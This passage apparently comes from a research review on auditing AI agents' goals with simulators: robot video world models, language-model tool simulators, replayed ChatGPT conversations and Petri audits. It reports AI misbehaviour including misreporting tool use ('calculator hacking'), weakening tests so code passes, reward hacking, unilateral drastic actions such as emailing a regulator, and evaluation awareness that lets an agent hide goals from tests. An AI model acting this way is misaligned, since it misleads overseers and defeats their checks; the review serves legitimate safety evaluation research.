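The most thorough test of this method on altered scenes is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video diffusion model, on a large robotics dataset. The simulator takes an image of the scene and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the frames those poses would produce. The robot has two arms and four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The researchers tiled the four views into a single picture so the model would generate them together and keep them consistent.

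The study tested eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes differed in the positions of the objects, the clutter on the table and the backdrop. The instructions were varied by rephrasing them, adding typing errors, translating them or changing how specific they were. Each simulated episode started from a real first frame and lasted eight seconds, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. Including the altered scenes described below, the study compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

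To measure whether the simulator put policies in the right order, the researchers used the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i*. For each pair of policies, the violation is the difference between their real success rates if the simulator orders them wrongly, and zero if it orders them correctly. The MMRV takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over all *n* policies:

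MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| · **1**[simulator and reality order *i* and *j* differently].

Suppose that three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. It has swapped the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.10. The worst violations for the three policies are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, so the MMRV, which is their mean, is 0.067. Reversing the whole order would give 0.267. Swaps between policies that perform almost equally add little to the MMRV. It also ignores the absolute level of the predictions, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still get 0, the best possible score.

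In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

The researchers then changed the scenes by describing each edit in words, which an image-editing model applied to the picture from the overhead camera. A second fine-tuned version of Veo generated the three other views to match. The edits were of four types: a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The researchers also rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could, and ran five of the checkpoints in both the simulated and real versions.

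For Policy A, which had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that toys would harm performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. These predictions matched the real trials closely, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 across the types of change. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were so few types of change. With only four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have a correlation at least that far from zero about 14% of the time.

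In a comparison of the five checkpoints under each type of change, the predictions were best for backgrounds and distractions. Every checkpoint did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the checkpoints hard to tell apart. This is a drawback for goal audits because a new object gives the agent something new to pursue or ignore.

The researchers describe several other limits. Contact between the gripper and small objects is hard to simulate, and in one episode a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Eight seconds is long enough to see which object an arm reaches for, but too short to catch an agent that would abandon its task after a minute. Human scoring also limits how many episodes anyone can run.

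### A goal, a habit or a failure of recognition

One altered scene came close to revealing a goal. The original instruction was to put a banana in a bowl using a handover. The researchers added a pink kitchen brush to the scene and replaced "banana" in the instruction with "pink brush". In the simulated episode, Policy A still moved toward the banana. After watching the generated videos, the researchers concluded that in a significant portion of the failures with new objects, the policy similarly moved toward something familiar.

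An auditor might conclude that the policy's goal is to move bananas. It might also have a habit of repeating the movement it learned for this scene, or it might not know what a pink brush looks like and fall back on an object it does recognize. These explanations agree about the recorded episode but differ about others:

| Change to the episode | Banana goal | Habit tied to the scene | Failure to recognize the brush |
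|---|---|---|---|
| Move the banana across the table | Reaches for the banana in its new place | Reaches for the old place | Reaches for any familiar object |
| Swap the banana for a familiar cup | Has no reason to take the cup | Reaches for the same place | May take the cup |
| Leave the banana and ask for a familiar cup | Still takes the banana | Probably still takes the banana | Takes the cup |

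The study didn't report these variations. Experiments on other robot policies make a banana goal the least likely of the three explanations. In *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained a robot policy without showing it the instructions. It succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a policy that could read them, because the scene alone nearly always indicated the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), when the instruction changed, some of the policies' grasps landed around the newly named object and others around the object from the training task. With no instruction, most grasps centred on the training object. A policy like this would go for the banana because it has always done so in front of that table.

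The wording may also contribute. "Put pink brush in bowl with handover" differs from the original instruction only in the name of the object. According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), an instruction can trigger a familiar trajectory without the policy locating the named object in the image.

There is also evidence for a failure of recognition. *InstructMove* (2026) kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction to π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. When the instruction named a different visible object, the policy reached for it 72% of the time, so the wording did affect its choice. But when the instruction was empty or named an absent object, the policy still reached for something in at least 99% of scenes. If Policy A behaves similarly, it would also pick up something when it couldn't match a name to any object on the table, and the banana was available.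 *WorldGym* (2026), another study of robot policies in a learned simulator, reports that current policies struggle to distinguish objects by shape.

Whether a behaviour is a habit or a goal depends partly on how widely it holds across situations. If Policy A followed the banana around the table, reached past obstacles to get it and ignored every other instruction, an auditor would be right to call that a goal, however it arose. So far, the episode supports only the narrower claim that, with an unfamiliar object, this policy stops following the instruction and falls back on something familiar. Even that claim rests on generated videos. The real trials confirmed that unfamiliar objects lowered success the most, but the study doesn't report how often the real robot went for the banana.

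The unsafe behaviours from the same study, touching the hand and closing the laptop on scissors, are better supported because they recurred with real props. The researchers used a language model to filter the test scenes. Each scene had to contain a hazard that could be identified only by combining the picture with the request, and some ambiguity about which object, destination or movement was safe. They left out requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, which a separate filter could reject without running the robot.

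The match with reality shows that a learned simulator can correctly predict what a policy will do in a newly invented scene. The study presents the unsafe episodes as examples and gives no rate, so it is unclear how many simulated hazards would fail to recur in reality. An auditor could test whether the policy gives any weight to avoiding people by offering a slightly longer route to the red block that avoids the hand. If the robot still touched the hand, and its responses elsewhere showed that it had detected the hand, poor recognition would be a less likely explanation.

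### How well other video simulators predict behaviour

Guo and colleagues ran three public robot policies from the same first frames in the simulator Ctrl-World and on a real robot, on tasks such as folding towels and closing laptops. The rate at which a policy followed instructions in the simulator closely matched the real rate. Task completion rates matched less closely, and the simulator tended to underestimate them. The errors came from collisions, rotations and objects that slid away.

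For a goal audit, this is mostly good news, because what the robot tries to do matters more than whether its grip holds. A more worrying error is that the simulator sometimes didn't show the robot retrying after a failed attempt, as real policies tended to keep doing. Persistence after failure is among the best evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, and an auditor who relied on the simulator could miss that evidence.

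Guo and colleagues also noticed that a policy tends to grasp the same object when it starts from the same frame with the same instruction. They got more varied behaviour by rephrasing the instruction or moving the arm to a random starting position.

WorldGym takes a simpler approach than Ctrl-World. Its first version, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), trained a single video model on data from nine types of robot and from LIBERO, a coded simulator, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each generated episode had succeeded. It then compared the results with true success rates measured in LIBERO. For a policy whose own episodes were part of the training data, the video model's predictions were too low: 69% success on one group of tasks when the true rate was 91%, and 16% on another when it was 47%. When random noise was added to the policy's actions, the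 predictions became far too high. The model predicted 50% success with a little noise, when the true rate was 9%, and 12% with the most noise, when the policy never succeeded.

The model still ranked the noisy policies correctly. But its bias depended on how familiar the actions were, and the agents that most need an audit may act in unfamiliar ways.

Some other simulators make tasks easier than they are in reality. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, and ProWorld does it for weak policies. Wang and colleagues fitted a line to ProWorld's predictions for three policies on four tasks. Without simulated examples of failure in the training data, the line predicted about 18% success for a policy that never succeeded in reality. Adding 71 hours of simulated robot data with varied failures, in a training set of about 6,500 hours, reduced this to about 11%.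 The correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. Predictions can therefore correlate strongly with real success rates and still be much too high, so an auditor who needs absolute rates has to correct the predictions with some real trials.

The same test gave a correlation of 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. ProWorld's training included a stage that adapted it to the target robot, which may explain some of its lead. Its correlation also covers 12 policy-task pairs, so part of it may come from predicting which tasks are harder for every policy.

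Some of the highest scores come from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted success rates of six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, and the MMRV was only 0.002. The researchers gave the simulator each policy's recorded actions from the real episode, so the policy never saw a generated frame. This tests whether the simulator correctly predicts the effect of a given movement. Because the policy makes no choices during the test, the result can't show what an agent would choose in a changed scene.

 

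Success rates also leave out how an agent fails, which an auditor often wants to know. Reaching for the wrong object and dropping the right one both count as failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven simulators and finds that a simulator can match real success rates without reproducing how policies fail or the conditions under which they start to fail. This was true even of the simulator that tracked success rates best. In *PlayWorld* (2026), researchers trained a simulator on a robot's unsupervised play. The simulator's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with real ones. People also labeled the types of failure in simulation and in reality, which is closer to what a goal audit needs.

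Failures are also the outcomes that simulators are most likely to omit. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a robot world model on 231 failed episodes outside its training data. The released model generated video that looked like success for 58.0% of them, and a version with extra training on failures still did so for 45.0%.

Automated scoring has made larger tests possible since the Veo study. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's robot tests in five simulators, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to score episodes on a four-point scale, and its scores exactly matched people's on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Standard measures of video quality were less reliable. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a simulator that generates a frozen picture has a perfectly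 steady background but does not respond to anything the agent does.

All of these comparisons depend on which policies the researchers tested. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the simulator. An auditor who suspects an unusual goal should therefore check the simulator on episodes where a policy pursued the wrong goal, as well as on ordinary successes and failures.

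## Simulating tools and text for language-model agents

A language-model agent that works through tools receives nearly everything as text. It sends a command or a structured request, known as a *tool call*, and gets back a file listing, a search result or an error message. A second language model can therefore serve as the simulator, with no need to generate images. It reads the episode's history and the latest tool call, then writes the reply the real tool would have given.

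Suppose a coding agent has to get a failing test suite to pass, and an auditor wants to know whether its goal is working code or only passing tests. On easy bugs, both goals lead to the same actions. The auditor could simulate a case where the bug is hard to fix and the agent can edit the test file. The simulator writes output showing failures when the agent runs the tests, and writes the test file's contents when the agent opens it. The auditor can then see whether the agent repairs the code or weakens the test.

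### Training a model to write the replies

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June, Alibaba's Qwen team describes two language models that it trained for this job. The simulator predicts the next observation *ô*ₜ₊₁ as

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where the *o*'s are the observations so far, the *a*'s are the agent's actions, and *c* is a written description of the environment. The description lists the available tools and can include the starting state, such as the installed packages and the files on disk. It can also specify what should happen. In one example, the simulator has to imitate a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software package downloads normally and then fails to unpack. An auditor could create counterfactual episodes in the same way, by changing a sentence of the description.

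The models cover seven domains: command-line terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking language models to outside services. For phones, browsers and desktops, the simulator works with text that lists the elements on the screen instead of the picture a user would normally see.

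Training had three stages and used more than 10 million recorded interactions. In the first stage, continual pre-training, the models learned to predict tool replies from recordings. They also trained on professional texts, because simulating some tools requires specialist knowledge, such as medical knowledge for a hospital's software. Many recorded replies just repeat the request, so the team counted only 5% of the text in those replies towards the training objective.

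The next stage was supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples in which a model reasons about the effects of an action before writing the reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, another language model scored each predicted reply on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and coded checks supplied a tenth of the reward. The simulator learned to raise its scores by adding self-praise, such as a remark that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. In an audit, such remarks could lead an agent to believe that a failed action had worked. The coded checks helped to counter the self-praise.

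The team tested the models on 2,170 steps recorded in real environments, comparing each simulated reply with the real one. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 before the specialized training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.25, so an auditor may not need a specialized simulator. Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, because simulating search results requires information about what is currently on the web.

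Invented facts can be useful in training. The Qwen team also trained search agents in fictional worlds, where the agents had to search because they could not answer from memory. These agents then did well on real search tasks. However, the team found that the simulator's replies get worse without a detailed starting state.

### Keeping track of what the agent has changed

If an agent deletes a file, a later attempt to read that file should fail, even if the deletion produced no output. The simulator therefore has to keep track of changes that may never have appeared in the text. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict such changes, using 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments, including a fund-management system and a login service. For each call, a model was given the tool's code and the complete state of the environment before the call.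 It had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored state. The researchers ran the real code to check both answers.

When a tool call changed nothing, all seven models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed one item, they were right 36–72% of the time, and when it changed five, no model was right more than 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this the "state-change cliff". Accuracy was somewhat higher for some larger updates that repeated a simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best overall score only from 42.3% to 43.5%, though newer models may do better.

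The scoring is stricter than an audit requires. Every stored value has to match, including some that nobody could predict, such as the exact time a call ran. Such values appear in 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes. In one login call with five changes, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, an error that would rarely affect an agent's choices.

Some errors in simulated tool responses would put obstacles in an audited agent's way that the auditor never intended. In one test, a tool call marked a task as completed, and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, although its prompt listed the task as in progress. In another test, four models rejected a batch of valid wildlife sightings, three of the models on the grounds that ordinary latitudes were invalid.

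A wrong state can also go unnoticed because the reply looks right. Among failures with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the correct reply 50–64% of the time. In the test-suite example, the simulator might confirm the agent's edit to the code and then, several steps later, show test results for the unedited version. If the agent then gave up and changed the test, its goal might still have been working code.

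Liu and colleagues scored each step separately and always gave the simulator the correct state at the start of the step. In a full rollout, the simulator has to infer the current state from the history, which includes any mistakes it has already made.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator an explicit memory. Its system, Trace2Env, first converts recorded episodes into a reference book on how the environment behaves. During a new episode, the simulator, itself a language-model agent, consults the book and keeps a separate record of what is currently true. For each action the tested agent takes, the simulator proposes a reply and a list of changes to the record, and ordinary code checks the changes before saving them. The method needs only recordings, so it would suit an auditor who has logs of a company's internal system but cannot rebuild it.

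Long and colleagues also tested whether actions chosen in simulation would work in the real environment. They had an agent play simulated versions of two text games, then replayed its actions in the real games. The actions remained valid more often with Trace2Env than with a simulator that relied on a prompt alone.

### Forecasting a model's behaviour from recorded conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of these difficulties by simulating as little as possible. Their study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of four GPT-5 models. The researchers take a conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The part they keep is called the *prefix*. Everything the new model reads comes from real use, except the results of any tools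 it calls.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each of 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about a tool's results, a language model with a fixed grading prompt labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way once deployed. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had started using the method in its safety reviews.

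Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates and correlated with them at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation reflects stable differences between kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are more than a hundred times as common as others. A forecast that assumes no change from the previous model is harder to beat. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that they would beat it for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support this. Their forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average.

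The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted eight more accurately than the no-change forecast did. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. Of 13 large changes that both methods covered, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the existing tests seven.

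The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1 was released. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

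To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations then matched the real deployment, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment. The researchers also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older prefixes to measure how much error came from using old conversations.

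The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment contributed a factor of at least eight to the error in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the production version. They have since fixed this difference.

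Outside auditors can use a weaker version of the method, with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using these prefixes raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Forecast rates do not reveal goals, since a model might misuse its browser out of habit or to look diligent. The researchers did not alter the prefixes to distinguish between such explanations. They also simulated only one reply from the model, because early tests showed that adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Later turns could matter much more in a goal audit, because they show whether an agent keeps pursuing something after a setback. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find revealing situations, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

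### OpenAI's tool simulator

Coding agents make the environment much harder to reproduce, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

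- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result for an identical tool call and adapt the result for a similar one
- the codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands that did not need a network
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same trajectory in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the discriminator would pick the simulated continuation 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without the aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

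This result may not carry over to a goal audit. The researchers note that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, and an auditor deliberately makes counterfactual episodes depart from the record. The container is more promising because a command run on real code gives the correct result however unusual the agent's behaviour, as long as the container includes the agent's earlier changes.

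### Evaluation awareness

An agent may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and change its behaviour as a result. A simulator can reveal the test through small cues, such as files that are too tidy or a tool that never fails. This is especially damaging for a goal audit, because an agent with a goal its developers would not want has a reason to hide that goal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

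Williams and colleagues measured how easily their replayed conversations could be recognised as tests. They had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour and classify each as real use or a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how its developers oversee it ("metagaming").

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
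|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

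The 5.12% figure is encouraging for replayed conversations, where real users wrote the prompts, but it does not apply to scenes that a language model made up. A goal audit will often need such scenes, because the situation that would distinguish two goals may never have occurred in a recorded conversation.

### Petri: audits in which a model invents the scene

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generates the entire situation. An auditor model receives a short instruction about what to investigate. Over many turns, it writes the user's messages and the reply to every tool call the target model makes. A judge model then scores the transcript. The auditor can create situations that don't appear in any set of recordings, but the target often notices that something is wrong. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026)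 cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits. In another study, models rated Petri transcripts as less realistic than matching real ones 95% of the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways to make the audits more realistic. In one, *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts its next action, and a copy of the target model points out what makes it look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more convincing version. In the main experiments, four drafts went through two rounds of this and then competed in a knockout tournament. To measure realism, the researchers had a copy of the target compare each audit with a real conversation. Critique refinement increased how often the copy picked the audit as more realistic, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% to 6%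 for GPT-5.5.

Their other technique, DISH, runs the target inside the software it would use for real coding work, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still invents the scenario. In coding audits, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the techniques gave the best result for every target. But even when the researchers made the task ordinary by starting from the first message of a real coding session, neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

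The refined audits also elicited different behaviour. GPT-5.5 scored lower for concerning behaviour. In the original audits, much of that behaviour had been drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it took when a scene combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The refined audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher. It had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits, but in the refined ones it went along with harmful requests that a plausible superior had embedded in routine work.

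The refinement therefore changed what happened in the scene as well as how realistic it seemed, so an auditor cannot attribute a difference between the original and refined audits to evaluation awareness alone. To isolate the effect of evaluation awareness, the auditor would have to keep the wrongdoing, the order and the available contacts the same, and change only the cues that suggest a test.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade* that Petri's results also depend on the material available to the auditor model. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which in their audits meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Judges scored it from 1 to 10. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the average score for one combination of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When the auditor could read records of the target's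 behaviour on a related benchmark, the score for one combination rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase.

The targets were the same throughout, so these scores partly measure the auditor's choice of scenes. A high average score means that the auditor found a way to elicit the behaviour. Varying one feature of a scene, such as whether the agent could fix the bug honestly, while keeping the rest fixed would be more informative about the agent's goal. Editing a prompt or continuing a real transcript leaves the auditor model less of the scene to invent.

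### Is it enough to fool a discriminator?

If no possible discriminator could do better than chance, simulated and real continuations would have the same distribution given the same history. A score of 49.5% against GPT-5.4 shows only that one model found almost no difference it could use. Williams and colleagues improved the simulator's and discriminator's prompts together, over eight rounds in total, but a more capable agent might still notice cues that GPT-5.4 missed.

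An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a simulator is perfect in 99% of episodes and obviously wrong in the other 1%. It would win half of the perfect episodes and none of the flawed ones, so its overall win rate would be 49.5%, just below the 50% of a perfect simulator. If it failed when the agent tried something unusual, such as switching off a monitor, it would be wrong in the episodes that matter most to the auditor.

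Training a simulator by judging whether its text looks real is also unreliable. The Qwen team tried rewarding replies that a judge model classified as possible output from a real environment, and training barely converged. The judge too often rejected replies that were almost identical to the real ones. Scoring separate qualities and adding checks written in code worked better.

The replay test that Long and colleagues used comes closer to what an auditor needs, because it checks whether the simulator gets the consequences of actions right. But it doesn't show that the agent would have chosen the same actions in the real environment, even if those actions would be valid there.

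Realism alone will not reveal an agent's goal. No discriminator could distinguish a perfect copy of CoinRun's training levels from the originals, but the agent's goal would still be ambiguous.

Some unrealistic details are harmless. A timestamp that is wrong by 34 seconds could help a discriminator spot the simulation, but it is unlikely to affect whether an agent repairs the code or weakens the test. The simulator has to be right about whatever would lead agents with different goals to act differently. In the test-suite example, that includes whether the agent can edit the test file and how each edit changes the results. The simulator also has to avoid cues that would make the agent suspect it is being tested. Auditors can check whether a simulator is good enough in these respects by auditing models with deliberately planted goals and comparing their conclusions with those goals.

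## Modelling the agent's internal states

A simulator of images or tool replies generates only what the agent observes, so auditors must obtain the agent's internal state separately. They can do this in three ways, which provide different evidence about a goal.

Auditors can run the real agent on simulated observations, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved, and record its activations. These activations come from the agent's own weights even though the scene is simulated, and they can show, for example, whether the agent registers the moved coin.

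Auditors can also train a separate predictor on internal states recorded in real episodes to forecast what the agent will do next. The predictor needs no simulator and can work while the agent is in use. It may show what the agent is preparing to do in its present situation, but not what it would do in a different one.

A model can also generate the agent's internal states. An auditor who can run the agent can get its exact internal state for any observation, so generated states are useful mainly to someone who can't run the agent or who wants to alter its internal state directly. In either case, the agent might never reach the generated or altered state by itself.

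### Restarting an agent that has a memory

Many agents carry information from one step to the next, in a recurrent network's hidden state or a language model's conversation history. Suppose an auditor restarts a recorded episode at step 200 with one thing changed. If the auditor restores only the screen, the agent will have no memory of the earlier steps. It might search rooms it has already searched or ignore an instruction it received at step 1, and the auditor could mistake either for a sign of its goal.

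*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) provides a definition of when two memories are interchangeable. Two histories *h* and *h′* are equivalent if, for every possible sequence of future observations *o* and every sequence of future actions *a*,

*P*(*a* | *o*, *h*) = *P*(*a* | *o*, *h′*).

Checking the agent's next action is not enough, because two different memories can lead to the same action. For example, two memories may send the agent down the same corridor, but only one may include the key's location. The difference appears when the agent reaches a locked door.

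The simplest way to get a consistent memory is to save it at every step of the original episode. If it wasn't saved, the auditor can feed the recorded observations and actions through the agent again from the beginning. A saved memory is no longer consistent if the counterfactual changes something the agent saw before that memory was saved. For example, to test a different instruction at step 1, the auditor has to start at step 1, because the memory from step 200 still reflects the old instruction.

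Language-model agents may lose information that their visible messages don't contain. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) studies agents whose context is compressed partway through a task. In 52 of 265 cases, the agent had worked out a plan or conclusion in its reasoning but had not stored it anywhere that would survive the compression. The study's measure of later behavioural risk was 67% in those cases and 36% in the others. Comparing cases from the same task reduces the gap to about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 37. An auditor who rebuilds an agent's context from its visible messages could cause the same kind of loss.

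Saved activations are not a substitute for the text of a plan. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) swapped one plan for another in 80 text-based household tasks and measured the effect on a language model's hidden states. The effect was about a quarter as large at the second action after the swap as at the first.

The simulator has a memory too, and may not preserve a change the auditor makes. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced part of a simulator's internal state for one step with the values it would have computed from the real observation. In one CoinRun simulator, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The lasting part of the effect travelled through the newest generated frame in one simulator, through recurrent memory in another and through both in a third.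 An auditor who moves a coin in the picture should therefore check that it is still in its new place several steps later.

### Predicting a Sokoban agent's next five moves

Chung and colleagues compared simulation with reading internal states on Sokoban levels that have four boxes and four targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They trained four types of agent, each for 25 million steps:

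| Agent | How it chooses a move | Internal state used for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches ahead in a learned model, using a hand-written algorithm | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a learned model for planning | All the lines of play it tried, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no model of the game, but behaves as if it plans | The hidden states of its recurrent network |
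| IMPALA | Has no model and shows no sign of planning | The last layer of its image-processing network |

A separate neural network, the predictor, received the current board and the agent's current action and predicted the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the predictor predicted whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps.

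When trained on 50,000 recorded steps and given only the board and current action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan raised this to 87%, and Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. MuZero can still choose actions that differ from its plan, because it searches again at every step.

The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction only moderately. They may contain plans, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show which. They didn't improve forecasts for the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may have ignored the square because it never affected their reward. Giving the predictor IMPALA's earlier layers too improved these forecasts slightly, probably because those layers still encoded the square. An auditor who finds no trace of an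 object in one layer therefore can't conclude that the agent never detected it.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained a simulator of the game, ran the agent in it for five steps and gave the rollout to the predictor. This worked better on both tasks than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans, because the simulated game was almost identical to the real one. However, the two methods were tested on different agents. The researchers didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, because an agent that looks five steps ahead at each of five simulated steps needs a model that works for ten steps.

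They then made accurate simulation harder in three ways:

- They shrank the model, cutting the number of channels in its main layers from 128 to 32.
- They replaced a random 25% of the agent's actions with doing nothing, although the model could predict only one outcome for each action.
- They displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position.

Action predictions based on simulated rollouts generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. A plan can remain informative even when its imagined boards are wrong, because MuZero's search depends mainly on good estimates of reward and future value. A simulated agent has to respond to the faulty boards, which may be unlike any it was trained on. For the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

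The pictures from the degraded models explain some of these losses. In the small model, the agent pushed a box through a wall and the blue square vanished. In the model of the game with random inaction, the agent faded from view, and it disappeared entirely when its displayed position was unreliable.

Training a model only to support good play does little to make it represent the blue square, which never affects reward. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that penalized the distance between the predicted picture and the true one. With this term, the full-sized model kept the square, but the small model still lost it. The same problem could ruin a goal audit, because an agent may have learned to pursue something that doesn't affect its reward.

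Many audits also need less detail than five exact moves. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) finds that agents' internal dynamics predict broad outcomes, such as whether an episode will succeed, better than they predict exact near-term events. Predictions of broad outcomes could still help an auditor decide which episodes to examine.

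In 2024, Chung and colleagues expected simulation to be unsuitable where raw observations, such as a self-driving car's camera input, are hard to predict. Video simulators have since made simulation practical for many robot tasks.

### Models that generate internal states

An auditor who can only watch an agent can propose an internal state for it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) generates many small Python programs that could explain the agent's behaviour and gives more weight to those that predict it well. Each program keeps an internal state, updates it from the latest observation and action, and uses it to choose the next action. In one example, a robot picks up a toy, which fits both tidying the bedroom and putting toys on chairs. Once the robot places the toy on a chair, the programs for the second activity gain weight and predict its later moves. The programs are readable guesses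 about the agent's goal, but their internal states are invented, so they have the same weakness as an imitator trained on logs.

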